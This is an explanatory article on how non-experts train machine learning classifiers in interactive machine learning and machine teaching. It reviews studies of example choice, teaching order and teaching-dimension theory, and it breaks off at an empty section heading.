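# How Non-Experts Train Machine Learning Systems: Strategies, Understanding and Trust

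## What does a non-expert do in interactive machine learning?

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In interactive machine learning, a person trains the model in a rapid loop by giving some input, seeing what the model now does, and giving more input in response. That person is often a non-expert, who has no formal training in machine learning but may know a great deal about the task. Musicians have used this method to build instruments that respond to gestures, and interface designers have used it to make software that finds a hand in a camera image. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) suggests that recommender systems are perhaps the most familiar case. A viewer marks a film as liked or disliked, the suggestions change, and the viewer corrects them again if they are worse.

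Most of the research belongs to human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The researchers study the person as closely as the algorithm.

### Two spice jars, three rounds

Suppose someone wants a phone to distinguish a jar of cumin from a jar of curry powder. The phone needs a classifier, a model that assigns an input (here a photo) to one of several categories ("cumin" and "curry").

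In round one the person takes ten photos of each jar and gives every photo a label, which is the name of its category. The twenty labelled photos are the teaching set. The software turns each photo into a list of numbers, called features. Real image models compute many features, but this example uses only how yellow the spice looks, from 0 to 1, and how dark the background is. With two features, each photo can be plotted as a point on graph paper, and training means finding a line, called the decision boundary, with the cumin points on one side and the curry points on the other. The person then tries a few new photos taken in the same spots as before, and the phone classifies them all correctly.

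When the person carries the cumin over to the stove, the phone labels it "curry". Every cumin photo happened to have a pale worktop behind it, and every curry photo had the black stove. A line based on darkness alone sorted all twenty photos correctly, and nothing in the teaching set made yellowness a better guide than darkness.

In the second round, the person fixes this by adding photos of the cumin by the stove and the curry on the worktop, and the software retrains. Darkness no longer separates the jars, so the new boundary has to rely on yellowness. Cumin scores about 0.2 and curry about 0.7, so the boundary falls halfway between them, at 0.45. The phone now identifies both jars correctly in both places. In the evening, though, the kitchen lamp makes everything yellower, so the cumin scores 0.5 and the phone gets it wrong again.

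In round three the person adds some lamplit photos of both jars. The boundary moves up to about 0.6, between lamplit cumin and daylit curry, and the next test goes well, even in another room. The classifier now shows some generalisation, meaning it correctly classifies inputs that were not in the teaching set. The person still doesn't know how far this extends, for example whether the classifier would work on a different brand of jar.

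*Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose three similar household objects, such as three spices, and trained a classifier with 30 photos of each. The worker tested the classifier with 15 more photos, then retrained it from scratch with 90 new ones and tested it again. The classifier was a neural network already trained on a large general collection of images, so only its last layer had to learn from the worker's photos. One participant thought an error was due to the black stove behind the curry, which might have looked like the black cap of the cumin jar. The phone displayed a label without a reason for it, so the participant could only have checked this guess by changing the background and trying again.

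Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe the loop as "set-and-check" and give four reasons it is hard to design for. People are inconsistent. The software cannot determine which property of an example the person had in mind (for example, the person meant the jar, but the photo also contained a stove). The model changes in ways its user may not expect. Training has no natural end, because a perfect model may be neither possible nor worth the effort.

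### Conventional practice and the Crayons system

In conventional practice, the people who want a model do not train it themselves. *Machine Teaching* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) describes the routine in a company's product group. A "problem owner" collects data, writes labelling guidelines, and sends perhaps 50,000 examples to other people to label. A machine learning expert picks the algorithm and its settings. Engineers adjust the features and try the model on a fraction of the live traffic. If it does badly, everyone starts again, and each pass typically takes weeks.

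Amershi and colleagues describe a case in which machine learning specialists grouped protein structures by computer and then met with biochemists to review the results. When the biochemists said that two particular proteins did not belong together, the specialists adjusted the parameters and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. This was so slow that the specialists eventually wrote software for exploring many groupings in one sitting. According to Amershi and colleagues, interactive machine learning differs from the older routine in three ways: the model updates immediately, each update concerns one aspect of the model, and the change is small. A user who has just added five photos can therefore see how they changed the model.

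The phrase "interactive machine learning" goes back at least to *Interactive machine learning* (2000), a University of Waikato working paper by Ware, Frank and colleagues, who used it in a different sense. In the journal version, *Interactive machine learning* (2001), users built the classifier by hand on a two-dimensional display, often without help from a learning algorithm. The present meaning comes from Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen at Brigham Young University, whose paper *Interactive machine learning* (2003) proposed a model in which users "train, classify/view and correct". Amershi and colleagues credit this paper with bringing the term into human–computer interaction.

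The system behind it was Crayons, which Fails and Olsen presented in full the same year in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*. Crayons was for interface designers who knew nothing about image processing. To build a hand tracker, a designer loads some pictures, paints a few pixels of the hand with a "Skin" crayon and a few elsewhere with a "Background" crayon, and asks for a classifier. The software computes about 175 features for each pixel and trains a decision tree, a branching series of threshold tests on those features. It then shows how it classified every pixel by overlaying semi-transparent colour on the picture. The designer paints over the mistakes and retrains the classifier.

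Fails and Olsen held that interactive machine learning works only if training takes one to three seconds. To reach that speed, their algorithm considers only the middle fifth of each feature's values when choosing where to split the data. The resulting trees learn less well, but the designer can correct them sooner, and Fails and Olsen judged this worthwhile.

They tested it on five briefly trained users and four tasks, and timed how long each user took to reach 98% agreement with a pixel-by-pixel classification made by hand. Average times ranged from 39 seconds for a laser spot to 5 minutes 20 seconds for skin. Users who painted a little and looked at the result finished sooner than those who painted a lot between rounds, though the paper gives no figures for this. Four of the five said they had mainly watched for what the classifier was getting right and wrong. They acknowledge that five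 people are too few for statistics. They also scored the classifiers on the training images, so the test shows how quickly people can fit a model to those images but not how well the model generalises to new ones.

### Users as people

By 2014 there were enough systems of this kind for Amershi and colleagues to criticize how designers thought of the user. They focused on active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples it is least sure of and asks a person to label them. Researchers call this person an "oracle" and assume they will keep answering. But in Maya Cakmak's experiments, a robot's constant questions annoyed the people teaching it, and some said they had started to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what they were teaching. Active learning needs fewer labels in theory, but that is less useful if the person providing them has stopped thinking.

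The article also argues that users and models influence each other. Students who built gesture-controlled instruments with Wekinator learnt to spot noise in their own examples and record cleaner ones, and some changed their goals to suit what the model could do. A professional cellist training a gesture recogniser discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought. If training changes the user as well as the model, an experiment on the algorithm alone, with a fixed set of labels, will miss much of what happens. Amershi and colleagues chose their cases to make this point and say that they did not survey the field exhaustively. They also report cases in which extra control hindered people, so they want every new kind of interface tested with its intended users.

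Labels are only one of the things that a person can give. The studies use six main kinds of input:

- Examples, which the person chooses or makes. In *TofuML* (2025), novices record sounds for each category, and the model then classifies whatever the microphone picks up.
- Labels, for items that the person or the algorithm has selected.
- Features, meaning advice about which properties matter. A person teaching a classifier to find recipe pages might point to the word "recipe".
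- Rewards, also known as evaluative feedback, for what an agent (a program that acts in some environment) has just done. In one experiment users dragged a mouse to praise or scold a simulated cook, and a longer drag meant a stronger reward.
- Demonstrations, in which the person performs the task.
- Instructions in ordinary language.

Recent systems often combine these kinds of input. In *InterPReT* (2026), laypeople's instructions determine the structure of an agent's decision-making, and their demonstrations set its numerical weights. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) describes a system that learns from people who talk while they show it what to do. In every case, the algorithm limits how people can teach, since they can use rules or features only if the learner accepts them as input.

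### Two meanings of "machine teaching"

Much of this literature is called machine teaching, a term with two meanings. Simard and colleagues use it to describe a person, the teacher, transferring knowledge of a concept to a learning machine by picking examples, labelling them, suggesting features, stating how categories relate, or breaking a hard concept into easier ones. Their research aims to make teachers more productive. They expect most teachers to be experts in subjects other than machine learning, and estimate that there are tens of millions of such people, compared with tens of thousands of machine learning experts.

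*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) defines machine teaching as a mathematical problem in which a teacher who already knows the correct model looks for the best training set from which a given algorithm will reproduce it. The paper's opening example can be applied to the jars, if the true boundary between cumin and curry is a yellowness of 0.6 and the learner should place it to within 0.001. A learner that receives photos at random needs about 1,000 of them, because n random points leave gaps of roughly 1/n. A learner that can choose which photo to ask about needs about ten, because each answer halves the range where the boundary could be. A teacher who knows the boundary needs two photos, a cumin at 0.5995 and a curry at 0.6005, since any line between them is close enough.

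In one general form, the teacher picks the teaching set D that minimises

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η|D|

where θ* is the target model, θ̂ is the model that the algorithm produces from D, |D| is the number of examples, and η is the price of each one. Solving this requires knowledge of the algorithm. To teach the line y = 2x to ordinary least squares, which simply fits the data, the single point (1, 2) is enough. Ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero, would learn a slope of 1 from the same point if its penalty weight is 1. The teacher has to overstate the case and supply (1, 4).

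The two schools take nearly opposite views of how much a teacher should deal with the learning algorithm. Simard and colleagues want teachers not to have to think about it, while Zhu and colleagues define their basic problem in terms of it. The teacher in their mathematical account need not be human or well-meaning, and can be an attacker who feeds a spam filter misleading emails. Zhu and colleagues also allow for a teacher who sees only the learner's results, and Hong and colleagues put their phone users in this category. Someone with two spice jars knows which jar is which, but not where the boundary between them falls among the model's features. The two-photo minimum is therefore useful for measuring how well such a person teaches, but it doesn't accurately describe how they teach.

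Researchers still use the terms "machine teaching" and "interactive machine learning" inconsistently. Pinhanez (2019), in *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, calls both terms overloaded and would reserve "teaching" for methods that people use to teach each other, such as definitions and demonstrations. In *Interactive machine teaching*, Ramos, Meek and colleagues (2020) merge the two names to describe an iterative process in which a person acts as the teacher.

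### Who counts as a non-expert

Researchers have no agreed test for who counts as a non-expert, and their criteria include quite different people. Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, found no clear dividing line in earlier work and used degrees as an approximation. Their non-experts had no degree in machine learning, statistics, mathematics or artificial intelligence, and were actively building a model for their own purposes. The researchers interviewed 14 such people and ten consultants, and surveyed 98 more people who identified themselves as non-experts. Most of the whole group were trained software engineers.

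Cinca, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *What are they not telling me?*, used almost the opposite criteria. Their 20 novices had to confirm that they had never taken a machine learning course for credit and had never applied machine learning, even through a graphical tool. They could have statistical training, and at least nine held doctorates. A statistician who has never trained a model could join this study but not that of Yang and colleagues, while a self-taught hobbyist with three finished models could join only the Yang study. The same hobbyist would count as an expert in *CUVE* (2026), which compared a visual tool with Python code in a study of 16 people, because having made one model was enough to qualify.

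Hong and colleagues advertised their task in plain words and asked people to rate their own familiarity with machine learning. Six had never heard of it, 45 had heard of it without knowing what it does, 48 claimed a broad understanding, and one claimed extensive knowledge. The researchers kept all 100 in the analysis. Self-ratings are easy to collect, but people with the same knowledge may rate themselves differently.

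Self-reported expertise is also less reliable when payment depends on it. *PatchLens* (2026), a study of a tool that explains language models to lay people, paid participants $12 for finishing and 14 cents if their background in AI disqualified them. Four people resubmitted the opening survey with altered answers until they qualified, and the researchers removed them. A screening quiz would measure knowledge more directly than a degree or self-rating, but people could still pass for novices by deliberately answering wrongly.

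The studies rely on four main records of what participants do and think. Only logs capture behaviour directly. They store each action and example, such as the 22,500 photos that Hong and colleagues collected. In a think-aloud protocol, participants say what they are thinking while they do the task. In interviews, participants explain their choices. A retrospective interview takes place after the task, often using a recording of it. Questionnaires collect ratings, usually through Likert items, which have a fixed scale of answers, such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

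## Which examples do people choose when they teach a classifier?

Correctly labeled examples can still mislead a classifier if they are poorly chosen, as the photos of the cumin and the curry did. The main problem with those photos was their variability, which is how much the examples of one category differ from one another. Two studies examined how non-experts choose examples. In one, 12 novices drew pictures for a neural network, and in the other, 100 crowdworkers photographed everyday objects such as cereal boxes and spice jars.

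### Twelve novices and a sketch recogniser

In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) investigated how novices handle a learning algorithm, how they interpret its behaviour, and what they do to "make it work". They built Marcelle-Sketch, a web application in which a person teaches a deep neural network to recognise drawings. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the weights in those layers. The training in Marcelle-Sketch is incremental, so the network updates as the person adds drawings.

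*Marcelle* (Françoise, Caramiaux and Sanchez, 2021) presents the toolkit behind the software and describes how the researchers used it for this research. They made a first version for a workshop on the streaming platform Twitch, where many people could try it at once. Within a month they had a second version for individual think-aloud sessions, held remotely in the first months of the Covid pandemic. In one task, participants had to separate images that the classifier had recognised well from images that it had confused. The software saved each drawing after every stroke, together with the model's prediction, and time-stamped actions such as adding a drawing to the teaching set or starting the training, so the researchers had a record of what participants did that didn't depend on what they said.

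Françoise and colleagues also describe a demonstration application similar to the one in the study. It updates its prediction with every stroke and shows the predicted label in the box where the person types the correct one. Someone sketching a cat can watch the label change as they draw the ears, then decide whether to add the picture to the teaching set.

Sanchez and colleagues describe the 12 participants' teaching strategies as "heterogeneous" and report that this variability affected how well the model performed. The order of the sketches also mattered, particularly early in the session, partly because the fourth sketch is a quarter of the teaching set when it is added, while the hundredth is only a hundredth. If one of the first two cats faces away from the viewer, half of the network's cat examples at that point are unusual. Separate theories and experiments address whether some orders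 are better than others.

Simple operations on the drawings helped participants understand the classifier. If someone lengthens only the ears and the label changes from "cat" to "rabbit", the ears must be the reason. Photographs rarely allow such a clean comparison, because moving the camera changes the background, the light and the visible side of the object all at once.

Sanchez and colleagues traced some of the participants' confusion to inherent properties of deep neural networks, which behave in ways a human pupil would not. A standard classifier divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on, so even an aimless scribble gets a label, sometimes with high confidence. The categories also share most of the network's weights, so a new drawing of a cat can change the prediction for a dog. In *Deep Learning Uncertainty in Machine Teaching* (2022), several of the same researchers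 later tried showing the model's uncertainty to non-experts who were training it on images of cards.

Twelve people are enough to show that novices teach in different ways, but too few to show how common each way is.

### A hundred crowdworkers and their cameras

In the study by Hong and colleagues, each worker chose one of five kinds of product (bottles, cereals, drinks, snacks or spices) and found three different products of that kind. The three had roughly the same shape and size, so the recogniser had to tell them apart by other features. The researchers recruited 143 people and excluded 43, mostly because the server failed under the load.

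The session began with a test of the untrained recogniser, which got the workers used to the camera. The phone then prompted them to train the recogniser to identify their objects robustly "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". The phone named the objects one at a time in random order, and the worker took all 30 photos of one before going on to the next. While the model trained, the worker wrote down what had seemed important. In the first test after training, the phone named an object, the worker photographed it, and the predicted label appeared for three seconds with no indication of confidence. Afterwards the worker wrote what they would do differently, then trained and tested the recogniser a second time.

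Hong and colleagues looked for patterns in the photos using thematic coding, which means sorting material into categories defined in a written codebook. They took their four main dimensions from research on human vision. People recognise a familiar object at any apparent size, in any position, from most angles and in most light, and the researchers wanted to see whether workers would try to teach the phone to do the same. Two researchers drafted codebooks separately and then merged them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

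The following table shows how many of the 100 workers varied each dimension for at least one object. The last column counts those who varied it for only one or two of the three objects in the first training round.

| Dimension | What had to differ between photos of an object | First training | First test | Uneven in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Camera distance, in four bands | 65 | 57 | 21 |
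| Viewpoint | Side shown, camera angle or position in the frame | 63 | 49 | 31 |
| Location | Background | 39 | 21 | 10 |
| Illumination | Exposure to light, or its source | 19 | 6 | 5 |

Of the 100 workers, 77 varied their training photos and 23 did not. Only 11 varied all four dimensions. They were far more likely to change the camera's distance or turn the object than to carry the object to another room. Only four changed the lighting without also changing the location.

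Familiarity with machine learning was a poor predictor of how much workers varied their examples. Of the 48 who claimed a broad understanding, eight varied all four dimensions and eight varied none. Of the 51 who claimed less, three varied all four and 15 varied none. The difference is in the expected direction, but the groups are small and Hong and colleagues report no test of it.

Workers' written answers did not always match their photos. When asked what was important, 52 workers mentioned some form of variety, using words such as "different", "various" and "multiple". One of them praised "different angles and perspectives" right after submitting 90 photos with no variation. That worker may have thought of variety only when asked the question, and did vary size and viewpoint in the second round.

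The codes for variation are yes-or-no, and a single photo can be enough for a yes. Someone who took 29 close-ups of a cereal box and one photo from across the room counts as having varied the distance, just like someone who took ten photos at each of three distances. The figure of 77 therefore includes people who varied their photos only slightly.

### Why variety helps, and when it misleads

Training adjusts a model to lower its average error over the teaching set. In symbols, the quantity to reduce is

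L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the number of photos, xᵢ is one photo, yᵢ is its correct label, f(xᵢ) is the model's output, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label. Now suppose a worker takes 30 identical photos of each of three objects. The 90 penalties have only three different values, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, each of which occurs 30 times, so

L = (30ℓ₁ + 30ℓ₂ + 30ℓ₃)/90 = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)/3

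This is the same formula as for a teaching set of three photos, so the other 87 add nothing. Real photos are never quite identical, because hands shake and light shifts, but near-copies still add almost nothing.

With so few distinct examples, many different rules fit equally well. In the first photos of the two jars, either the darkness of the background or the yellowness of the spice could tell them apart. Photos of both jars in both places ruled out darkness. Varying a property in this way teaches the model to ignore it, but the property has to be one that will change when the model is used. Photos from many angles in one bright kitchen do little to prepare a model for a dark cupboard.

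The workers did not have to teach all of this from scratch, because their photos trained only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers had already learned from other images and typically respond little to some changes, such as a small shift of the object within the frame. Variety in the photos is most useful for changes that those layers still respond to strongly.

Variation can also do harm if the worker varies the photos of one object but not those of another. Suppose a worker is teaching a model to distinguish a red cereal box from a blue one. The 30 photos of the red box include ten from close up, ten from a middle distance and ten from far away, while all 30 photos of the blue box are close-ups. Every distant photo in the teaching set shows the red box, so the model can learn that "distant means red". When the worker then photographs the blue box from across the room, its small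 size in the frame counts as evidence for red. Ten distant photos of the blue box would have removed this false cue.

Of the 77 workers who introduced some variation, 47 did so unevenly, applying at least one kind of variation to only one or two of their three objects. The other 30 treated all three objects alike, though none of them mentioned this as important. Of these 30, 16 treated their objects alike again in the second round.

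The worker who blamed a black stove for an error suspected a similar problem. If black appeared in the teaching set mostly as the cap of the cumin jar, the classifier would treat any patch of black as evidence of cumin, even one behind the curry. The worker proposed changing the colour of the background "to ensure that it knows what the actual object is". Photographing all the jars both by the stove and elsewhere would weaken the false cue, whereas permanently moving the curry away from the stove would avoid the error in the next test but leave the cue in place. The stove may not have caused the error, though, since two jars of yellowish-brown powder look alike even without it.

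Hong and colleagues' codes cannot detect the most extreme case of a false cue, because they compare photos of the same object and then check whether all three objects show the same kinds of variation. If someone always photographed the cumin on a pale worktop and the curry by a black stove, both sets of photos would score "no variation", and so would show no unevenness, even though the background would identify the object in every photo.

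The study offers only weak evidence that variety improved the workers' models. Hong and colleagues measured performance with the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two proportions: the share of photos labelled "cumin" that show cumin, and the share of cumin photos that received that label. They looked for the features of the training photos that best predicted each worker's score. Workers who varied the exposure to light tended to have higher scores, but only four people had done so. Those who took more photos against plain backgrounds tended to have lower scores, which the researchers suspect reflects a lack of diversity. The final statistical model did not include any of the codes for unevenness, or variation in the size, viewpoint or background of the training photos. It accounted for 28% of the differences between workers' scores.

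The result was probably weak because each worker's score came from testing their own model on their own photos, of objects that nobody else had. A model that relies on a false cue will pass a test in which the cue still holds. The case for variety rests mainly on how training works, with some support from Sanchez and colleagues' finding that variety affected performance.

### Sameness, labels and cinnamon

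Five of the 23 workers who varied nothing said they wanted their pictures to be alike. One wrote of needing "to be consistent" so that the pictures "looked similar", and another of "Keeping the pictures the same." Hong and colleagues count this among the workers' main misconceptions.

Thinking that the photos of each object should be as similar as possible is an understandable mistake, because consistency sometimes helps. In a school science experiment, students hold everything constant except the thing they are comparing. A worker who photographs all three jars on the same spot, from the same distance and in the same light does the same, and this keeps distance and background from becoming false cues. Hong and colleagues add that a model does better when its training photos resemble the photos it will later classify. But the phone was supposed to work anywhere, and near-identical photos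 of each object prepare it for only one place.

Workers also had beliefs about what the model could do with a picture. Of 100 workers, 98 included the logo or label of their objects, which was visible in about 85% of a typical worker's training photos. Eighteen said that labels were important, and many assumed in their answers that the phone would read them. One worker described the model "recognizing the different cereals by name", and another wanted a clear view of the writing.

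This classifier had no means of reading a word. It turned the whole photo, lettering included, into features of shape, colour and texture, and learned which of these went with which object. The workers' choice of photos was still a good one, because the label is usually where two packages differ most. Trouble would come with two jars of the same brand whose labels differ only in the words "cumin" and "curry". To a person who can read, these are as different as any two labels, while in the model's features they may be nearly the same. (Many current models that accept both images and text can read a label, so the belief is not wrong about all of today's systems.)

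Eight workers changed the shape of the object, for example by opening a lid, and four photographed the contents, such as cinnamon powder outside its jar. One of the four explained that the spice could be "portrayed" in different ways. But photos of the powder could teach the classifier little about the jar. A person who sees the two side by side understands that they belong together, while the classifier received two unrelated kinds of picture with the same label. None of these workers included the contents or the opened packages in their test photos, so they never found out whether the extra examples had worked.

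### A gentle test and a second attempt

The workers' first test photos varied less than their training photos on every dimension, and 30 workers did not vary their test photos at all. Some of this drop arose because the test allowed five photos of each object instead of 30, which left fewer chances for two photos to differ. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may also have found robustness hard to picture, assumed that the model would generalise on its own, failed to imagine where they might use it later, or wanted to finish. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021), children who had varied their training examples also began testing with pictures similar to the ones they had trained on.

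After saying what they would do differently, the workers took a second round of training photos, prompted by the message "now show us!" on the phone. The average F-score did not change meaningfully (0.746 after the first round and 0.749 after the second). Hong and colleagues compared the two rounds of photos on 25 codes and found only one significant change, which was that fewer people varied the background the second time (p = .037).

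That single result is weak evidence of a change, because 25 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one significant result by chance even if nothing had changed between the rounds. Hong and colleagues mention no correction for this. If the change was real, it went against the instruction to make the phone work anywhere. The researchers suspect that workers were trying to raise their scores by making the training photos more like the test photos. Tiredness would also explain it, since everyone had taken 120 photos by then and changing the background usually takes more effort than tilting the phone.

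Satisfaction explains part of why so little else changed. When asked what they would do differently, 22 workers said they would change nothing, and their models had an average F-score of 0.981 on their own test photos. One said the model "seems very robust". Such a high score is a sensible reason to stop if the test is demanding, though many of these tests were not. But the remaining 78 workers must have averaged about 0.68, so many of them had seen the phone make mistakes and had good reason to change something.

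Nineteen workers said they did not know what to change. Others may have chosen objects too similar for any photos to help much, since 38 of the 78 had chosen spices. One worker suggested picking objects that looked less alike.

The payment scheme may also have discouraged effort. Workers expected $5 for taking part, another $2 if their first set of photos passed a "robustness test", and $3 more if the second set did better. The researchers could not have built such a test for objects they had never seen, so they checked only that the photos were genuine and paid everyone the full $10. But as far as the workers knew, the bonus depended on a test whose contents they couldn't see, and their only feedback was one label at a time. Hong and colleagues concede that the incentive may have been too weak and that one chance to retrain may not have been enough. Their participants also had little personal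 use for the result, because developers usually design such recognisers for blind people.

Finally, people may have changed their teaching in ways the analysis missed. The yes-or-no codes do not capture changes of degree, so a worker who used two camera angles in the first round and ten in the second gets the same code both times. McNemar's test, which Hong and colleagues used for these codes, can also miss changes because it compares the number of people who took up a habit with the number who dropped it. If ten workers start to vary the viewpoint and ten others stop, the test shows no change, although twenty people have altered their teaching.

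Some workers do appear to have changed their strategies. Of the 22 who said they would add more variation, 13 introduced a kind they had not used before. Another five had already used the kinds they proposed and may have increased them, and only four did none of what they had proposed. Hong and colleagues conclude that most workers did not change their strategies, but their figures support only the narrower claim that the group as a whole did not move towards more varied photos or better scores.

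### Comparing drawings with photographs

Both studies found that non-experts shared no common method, even with the same software and instructions. Some people in both studies understood the model only partly. The photographers knew that angles and distances matter but expected the phone to be able to read. The people drawing learned from making simple changes to a sketch but had trouble understanding how neural networks behave. In both studies, how much people varied their examples was one of the main differences in how they taught.

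The tasks differ too much for a closer comparison. A drawing contains only what the person puts into it, so it mostly lacks the accidental cues that can mislead a classifier trained on photos, such as a stove in the background, although a drawing's size or position on the page could still act as one. Photographers also get some variety just by moving, whereas people who draw a cat have to invent each new version of it. A lack of variety might therefore reflect carelessness in the photo study and a lack of ideas in the drawing study.

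Only the sketch study shows the order in which people gave their examples. Hong and colleagues' workers submitted their photos in blocks of 30 per object, and the model trained on all 90 together, so the order in which they took the photos did not affect the training. The fixed number also meant that workers could not decide, as teachers normally would, whether a difficult category needed more examples than an easy one.

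The two groups had very different opportunities to learn from the model. People using Marcelle-Sketch could update the model repeatedly within a session and adjust their next drawing each time. The crowdworkers saw 15 labels between their first teaching set and their last, and had one chance to start over. Because they failed to improve under those conditions, we should not expect the same of people who can correct a model example by example.

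## In what order do people teach, and is there a better order?

When novices taught a neural network to recognise drawings, the order of their sketches affected how well it learned. Theorists have two main answers about which order is best, and these answers conflict even for a task as simple as teaching a threshold on a line.

### Two answers for a row of jars

Suppose 100 jars stand in a row from palest to yellowest. The jars up to some point are cumin and the rest are curry. The change can come before the first jar, after the last, or in any of the 99 gaps between jars, so there are 101 possible thresholds. As with the earlier yellowness boundary, a learner that picks its own questions can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the remaining possibilities, which takes at most seven labels here. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, the last jar of cumin and the first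 jar of curry.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, generalised this count into a measure called the teaching dimension. It is the number of examples needed to teach the hardest concept in a class C, which here contains the 101 thresholds:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (the smallest |T| such that only c fits T)

T is a sequence of labelled examples and |T| is its length. If the whole row is cumin, one example is enough, because if the yellowest jar is cumin, all the others must be too. Most thresholds need two examples, so the teaching dimension is 2. The examples have to work for any learner that never contradicts them. Goldman and Kearns added this condition to exclude private codes, such as showing jar 37 to mean "the threshold is at 37".

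A class with the same number of concepts can be far harder to teach. Suppose at most one of the 100 jars has spoiled, which again makes 101 possibilities. If jar 37 is bad, showing jar 37 is enough, but if no jar is bad, the teacher has to show all 100, since any jar left out could be the bad one. The teaching dimension is therefore 100.

The second answer is curriculum learning, starting with easy examples and moving on to harder ones. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) hypothesised that this order speeds up training and helps some models avoid settling on a poor solution that no small adjustment would improve. With the jars, the teacher starts with the palest cumin and the yellowest curry, then moves on to colours that are harder to tell apart.

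The two answers differ because they assume different learners. Goldman and Kearns' learner is already set up to judge by yellowness, and starting with a hard case does it no harm. For that learner, the two end jars leave 99 of the 101 thresholds open, while the pair at the boundary leaves one. Other learners adjust a single rule a little after each example, and for them the order can matter. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that perceptron-type learners, which work this way, have better guarantees of fast learning when examples far from the boundary come first. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) adds that the classic measure does not apply to modern learners that select one rule by optimisation, and works out separate values for three of them.

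### Teaching a robot what a hand can grasp

In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) compared both answers with what people do. They paid 31 people (average age 21) from the University of Wisconsin–Madison campus to teach a humanlike robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. They do not report what the participants knew about machine learning.

Each participant first arranged cards with photos of everyday things, such as food, furniture and animals, along a ruler from least graspable (a building) to most graspable (a toothbrush). They then wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card, so each participant set their own order and their own boundary between the two labels. Next they left the room, supposedly so that the robot could study the row without seeing the labels. When they returned, they taught the robot by holding up one card at a time and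 describing how graspable the object was, using as few cards as they felt necessary. Sixteen participants could talk freely, and the other 15 could say only the two labels. Unknown to the participants, the robot learned nothing and only turned its gaze towards movement.

They used about eight cards on average, and Khan and colleagues sorted the sequences into three strategies:

- Extreme (14 people): start with objects at the two ends and move towards the boundary.
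- Linear (14 people): go through the row from one side to the other.
- Positive-only (3 people): show only graspable objects.

Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five somewhere else. Nobody started at the boundary between graspable and not graspable. When asked why, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

Khan and colleagues conclude that human teachers follow the curriculum principle, but by their own count fewer than half did. The distinction between the strategies is also imprecise. The researchers classified a person's sequence as extreme if the first two cards had different labels and as linear otherwise, except for two people whom they assigned by hand. In Zhu's (2012) slides on the same data, *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, three people had changed groups, which made 15 extreme and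 13 linear.

As evidence that the extreme group approached the boundary, the paper shows that the gap between the innermost "graspable" and "not graspable" cards shrank during teaching. However, this gap cannot grow, whatever the teaching order, so only the speed at which it shrinks is informative.

All three people who taught with only positive examples were in the group that could talk freely. Khan and colleagues suspect that these people thought they had explained the rule in words and needed no counterexamples. The paper reports the difference between the groups as significant (p = .04), but three people are very few, and chance alone would put all three in that group about one time in eight.

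### Why starting at the extremes can be rational

Khan and colleagues propose that the teachers assumed, perhaps subconsciously, that the robot would notice many features of each object and would not know which one mattered. A squirrel, for example, is graspable to some degree, but it is also shy, furry and fond of acorns. The researchers then show that a teacher who wants to minimise the learner's expected error after each step should start with the most and least graspable objects.

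In the model, every object has d features, each with a value from 0 to 1. Only graspability matters, and its true threshold is ½. The learner considers rules that use one feature and one threshold, keeps those that fit the examples so far, and picks one at random. The teacher begins with a graspable object at position a and an ungraspable one at position b.

The graspability rules that survive are the thresholds between b and a, a stretch of length a − b. The two objects also differ on the irrelevant features, and thresholds in those gaps survive too. Call the total length of those gaps c. A rule based on an irrelevant feature is wrong half the time, while a graspability rule with threshold θ is wrong on a share |θ − ½| of objects. Averaging over all surviving rules gives the expected error:

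R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

This is smallest when a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1)/2 and b = 1 − a.

If graspability is the only feature, c is 0 and the best pair is at the boundary. That pair brings the error close to zero, whereas a pair at the extremes leaves it at 25%. With ten features, c averages 3 and the best value of a is 0.94, close to the end of the line. A boundary pair now leaves the error at 50%, because almost every surviving rule uses an irrelevant feature. A pair at the extremes lowers it to about 44%, because many graspability rules survive, and even a mediocre one is more accurate than guessing.

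The best examples then move towards the boundary as teaching continues. A rule about shyness remains possible only if shyness happens to separate the graspable objects shown so far from the others, and each new card makes that less likely. With 100 features, the expected value of c falls from 33 after two cards to about 0.3 after eight, if half the cards show graspable objects. The model therefore reproduces both the extreme start and the gradual approach to the boundary.

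The data from the graspability task could also fit other explanations. This one covers only the extreme strategy, which 17 of the 31 people did not use. Khan and colleagues did not know how many features the teachers had in mind, so they drew curves for several values and found that some resembled the human data. The predicted benefit is also tiny when there are many features. With 100 features, the formula gives an error of 49.3% after an extreme pair and 50% after a boundary pair, a difference few teachers could notice.

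The model also relies on the assumption that people attend only to graspability. Without that restriction, as Zhu acknowledges in the slides, an ideal teacher would choose two objects that match on every irrelevant feature and finish after two cards, which people did not do. The participants gave a simpler explanation, that they wanted clear examples. The cards were also laid out in a row with a marker at each end, which may have encouraged people to start at an end.

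### When people do start at the boundary

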